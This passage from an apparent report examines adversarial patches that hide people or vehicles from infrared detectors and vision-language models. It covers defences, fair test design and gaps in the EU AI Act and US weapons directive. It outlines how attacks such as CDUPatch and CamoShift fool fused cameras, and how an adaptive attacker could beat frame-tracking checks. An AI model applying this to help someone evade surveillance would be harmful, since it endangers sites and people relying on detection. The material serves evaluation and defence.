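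The broadest comparison of patch defences is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors on ordinary photographs. Its 94,000 images contain 94 types of patch. Using these images to improve existing defences raised average precision by 15.09 per cent. The researchers also found that the detector's success in finding the attacked object is a much better guide to a defence's value than the defence's accuracy in locating the patch.

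Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defences in that comparison too. Defences held up relatively well if they used complex or randomised models or relied on properties that all patches share. Randomness makes it harder for an attacker to calculate what will happen to the patch, but it may hinder a search like UCGP's less, since that search already averages over many random distortions.

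Zhao and colleagues mention two earlier defences for infrared detectors. One trains the detector on images with random patches, and the other, DIFFender, uses an image generator to find and restore suspicious regions. Zhao and colleagues present their own method partly as an alternative, because it has no separate defensive module that could fail.

### Checking one camera against another

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. In a hypothetical example, a thermal camera and a second camera each detect 95 per cent of people and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty frames, and their errors are independent. An intruder wears a patch that hides them from the thermal camera 71 per cent of the time and has no effect on the second camera.

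| Rule | People with patches detected | False alarms in 9,980 empty frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera alone | 28% | 100 |
| Alert if either camera reports a person | 96% | 199 |
| Alert only if both do | 26% | 1 |

Requiring both cameras to agree before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker succeed by fooling either one. A site that wants protection against patches has to investigate whenever the cameras disagree, which adds work.

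The advantage shrinks if one object can fool both cameras. The two-camera patch described earlier did this only in image files, but *CDUPatch* (2025) reports physical tests of a single patch that hid cars from detectors that use both visible and infrared images. The researchers trained a program to predict how a coloured pattern looks in infrared, then searched for colours that fool the detector in both kinds of image. The patch worked from several angles and against different backgrounds, though its effect varied with physical conditions. If the thermal contrast comes from colours that absorb sunlight differently, it should fade after dark, when operators most need the thermal camera.

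A newer attack, CamoShift, exploits the way some detectors merge visible and infrared images. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) points out that earlier patches kept the visible and infrared versions of an object in the same place. CamoShift disturbs that alignment, so the features from the two cameras conflict when the detector combines them. It also looks more like ordinary camouflage. Running a separate detector on each camera and comparing the results might avoid this weakness, but the system would still be vulnerable to a patch that fooled both detectors.

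These attacks target closed-set detectors, and none of the defence studies cited here tested sensor agreement as a defence for an infrared VLM. Radar is still the better sensor to pair with a thermal camera.

### Successive frames and human reviewers

Comparing successive frames from one camera costs less than adding a second sensor. In the physical tests of UCGP, the classifier still recognised the wearer as a person in more than a quarter of the frames. Software that tracks a warm shape across frames could raise an alert when its label changes, for example from "person" to "giraffe" and back. An attacker who knows about this check could get round it by searching for a pattern that produces a consistent wrong label.

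No study cited here measured how well this defence works on thermal video. Someone could get a first estimate from Hu and colleagues' recordings by measuring the longest stretch in which the classifier never reported a person. That would be more useful to a guard than the share of frames that failed.

Human review has not been tested directly either. GPT-5's average rating of how natural the pictures looked fell from 3.26 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale with UCGP, so people would probably notice the pattern if they looked. But in the earlier fence camera example, the 14 or 15 people missed were all among the nearly 9,900 frames that raised no alert, so someone reviewing only the alerts would not see them.

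Checking a random sample of the frames in which the system raised no alert can reveal people it missed. If it missed 14 people, checking 200 frames gives a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 2,000 frames raises the chance to 96 per cent and would take about 33 minutes at one second each. Finding one person is enough to show that somebody is evading the system, although it may be too late to stop them. These figures assume that a tired guard can recognise a person in one second, which is worth testing.

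### A fair test before use

Studies of infrared attacks are hard to compare. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring success inconsistently and proposes a standard set of measures for physical attacks. The weaknesses already described suggest the following requirements for a VLM.

| Weakness in published studies | What a buyer should ask for |
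|---|---|
| Infrared pictures made from photographs | Recordings from the thermal camera that will be used, including warm evenings and bad weather |
| No random pattern in front of the camera | The same wearer with no patch and with a random pattern of equal area and temperature contrast |
| A few related image encoders | The model on offer, and attacks prepared on several different encoders |
| A person 6 to 13 m away | The real distances and viewing angles, with the person's size in pixels |
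| A patch made before the defence | An adaptive attacker with a stated amount of access and time |
| Any changed answer counts as success | Answers compared with what was really there, with and without the attack |

The random pattern separates two questions. The operator wants to know how many people the system misses, whatever the reason. The researcher also wants to know how much of that is due to the attacker's design:

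effect of the design = misses with the optimised pattern − misses with the random one

The difference is 89 points (94 − 5) for UCGP on synthetic pictures. For the airflow pattern, it is only about nine points when we count changed answers and use the unoptimised template for comparison. If the difference is small, better protection against ordinary disturbances may be more useful than a defence against optimised attacks.

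A fair test also needs enough independent trials. Hundreds of frames of one volunteer on one evening count as little more than one trial. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses fewer than one in twenty wearers, a buyer needs at least 59 independent trials with no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred takes at least 299, again with no misses. Few published physical tests come close to these numbers with different people, places and hours.

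Tests of a defence should also compare the model's answers with the truth. They should report both misses and false alarms at the same setting, before and after the defence is added, because a VLM can reach a perfect detection rate by reporting a person in every picture. For captions, they should check for a list of facts that a correct description must contain, such as two people and no vehicle, because a fluent description with the wrong number of people would still score well for similar wording.

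Different users can leave out different parts of the test. A mountain rescue team has little reason to test against an adaptive attacker, but it needs the trials with random patterns, warm rocks and small figures seen from above. A reconnaissance unit needs the whole test plus heated decoys. For a system that monitors a fence, the most useful single trial would be to have a team that knows the defence try to walk past undetected.

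### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making robustness a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and requires providers to address threats such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test, so a provider could decide that testing against a fixed adversarial patch is enough.

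Systems that detect people for border control are on the Act's high-risk list. Thermal cameras that only report a person at a warehouse fence or look for wildfires usually aren't. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for its duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control, so a system bought in 2026 may not have met them. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover most reconnaissance.

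The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers American weapons. It calls for realistic tests to show that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and for AI that withstands adversarial attacks and spoofing. This resembles the adaptive test described above, but again there is no numerical standard. If an approved autonomous weapon changes so much that the expected countermeasures differ substantially, senior officials must review it again. The directive also requires training and a clear display for operators, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

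However, the directive does not cover unarmed platforms or other systems that are not weapons. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, gives the example of an unarmed surveillance drone. If a VLM misreads thermal images from such a drone, and an officer uses its answer to choose a target for an aircraft, the directive governs the weapon but may not govern the VLM. The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that can attack only targets selected by a person.

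The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the latest version cited here is still the one from January 2023. CSIS wants the update to classify software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system itself. Such software would then face the same tests, provided it can act without further human intervention. Maven, whose users approve each target, might still fall outside that definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

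Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would go further for fully autonomous weapons by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety testing. Neither measure would reveal an error by a model that only describes pictures.

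The third document is the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary and does not approve products or set a pass mark. Its 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its terms, a wearable patch is an evasion attack and a planted backdoor is poisoning. A buyer could use these categories to specify in a contract which attacks the seller has tested.

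| Use | EU AI Act, Article 15 | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| US weapon that selects and attacks targets | No | Yes |
| Unarmed US reconnaissance drone | No | No |
| European military reconnaissance | No | No |
| Detecting people at an EU border | Yes, once the duties apply | No |
| Detecting people at the US border | No | No |
| Private fence camera in the EU | Usually no | No |
| Search and rescue or wildfire monitoring | Usually no | No |

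American border surveillance is a notable gap because it already uses detectors at scale. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that no government-wide American policy covered autonomous weapons in policing or border control, and that the directive did not bind the CIA. Other laws, such as those on privacy, negligence or procurement, may still apply to uses in the table's "no" columns, but they do not specifically require anyone to test a thermal VLM against an adaptive attacker.

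### What model makers allow

Contracts fill part of this gap, but they mostly restrict what a system is used for, not how often it errs. In its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It did not object to all military use, and Claude was already part of Maven. OpenAI's public usage policy forbids customers from using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, but the company supplies the Pentagon under a separate agreement, so the public policy is a poor guide to what the military may do.

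These terms also depend on enforcement, and they did not stop commercial models from marking targets in tests by Vals AI. A company can close an account if it notices misuse, but it may not notice a thermal image sent with a harmless-looking question.

Many of the models in the thermal studies carry even fewer restrictions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit what people use the model for. A border agency, an army or an opponent can download it without asking permission. Open access also makes proper testing easier, because a buyer can give the adaptive attacker full access to the model, which is difficult with a service that returns only text.
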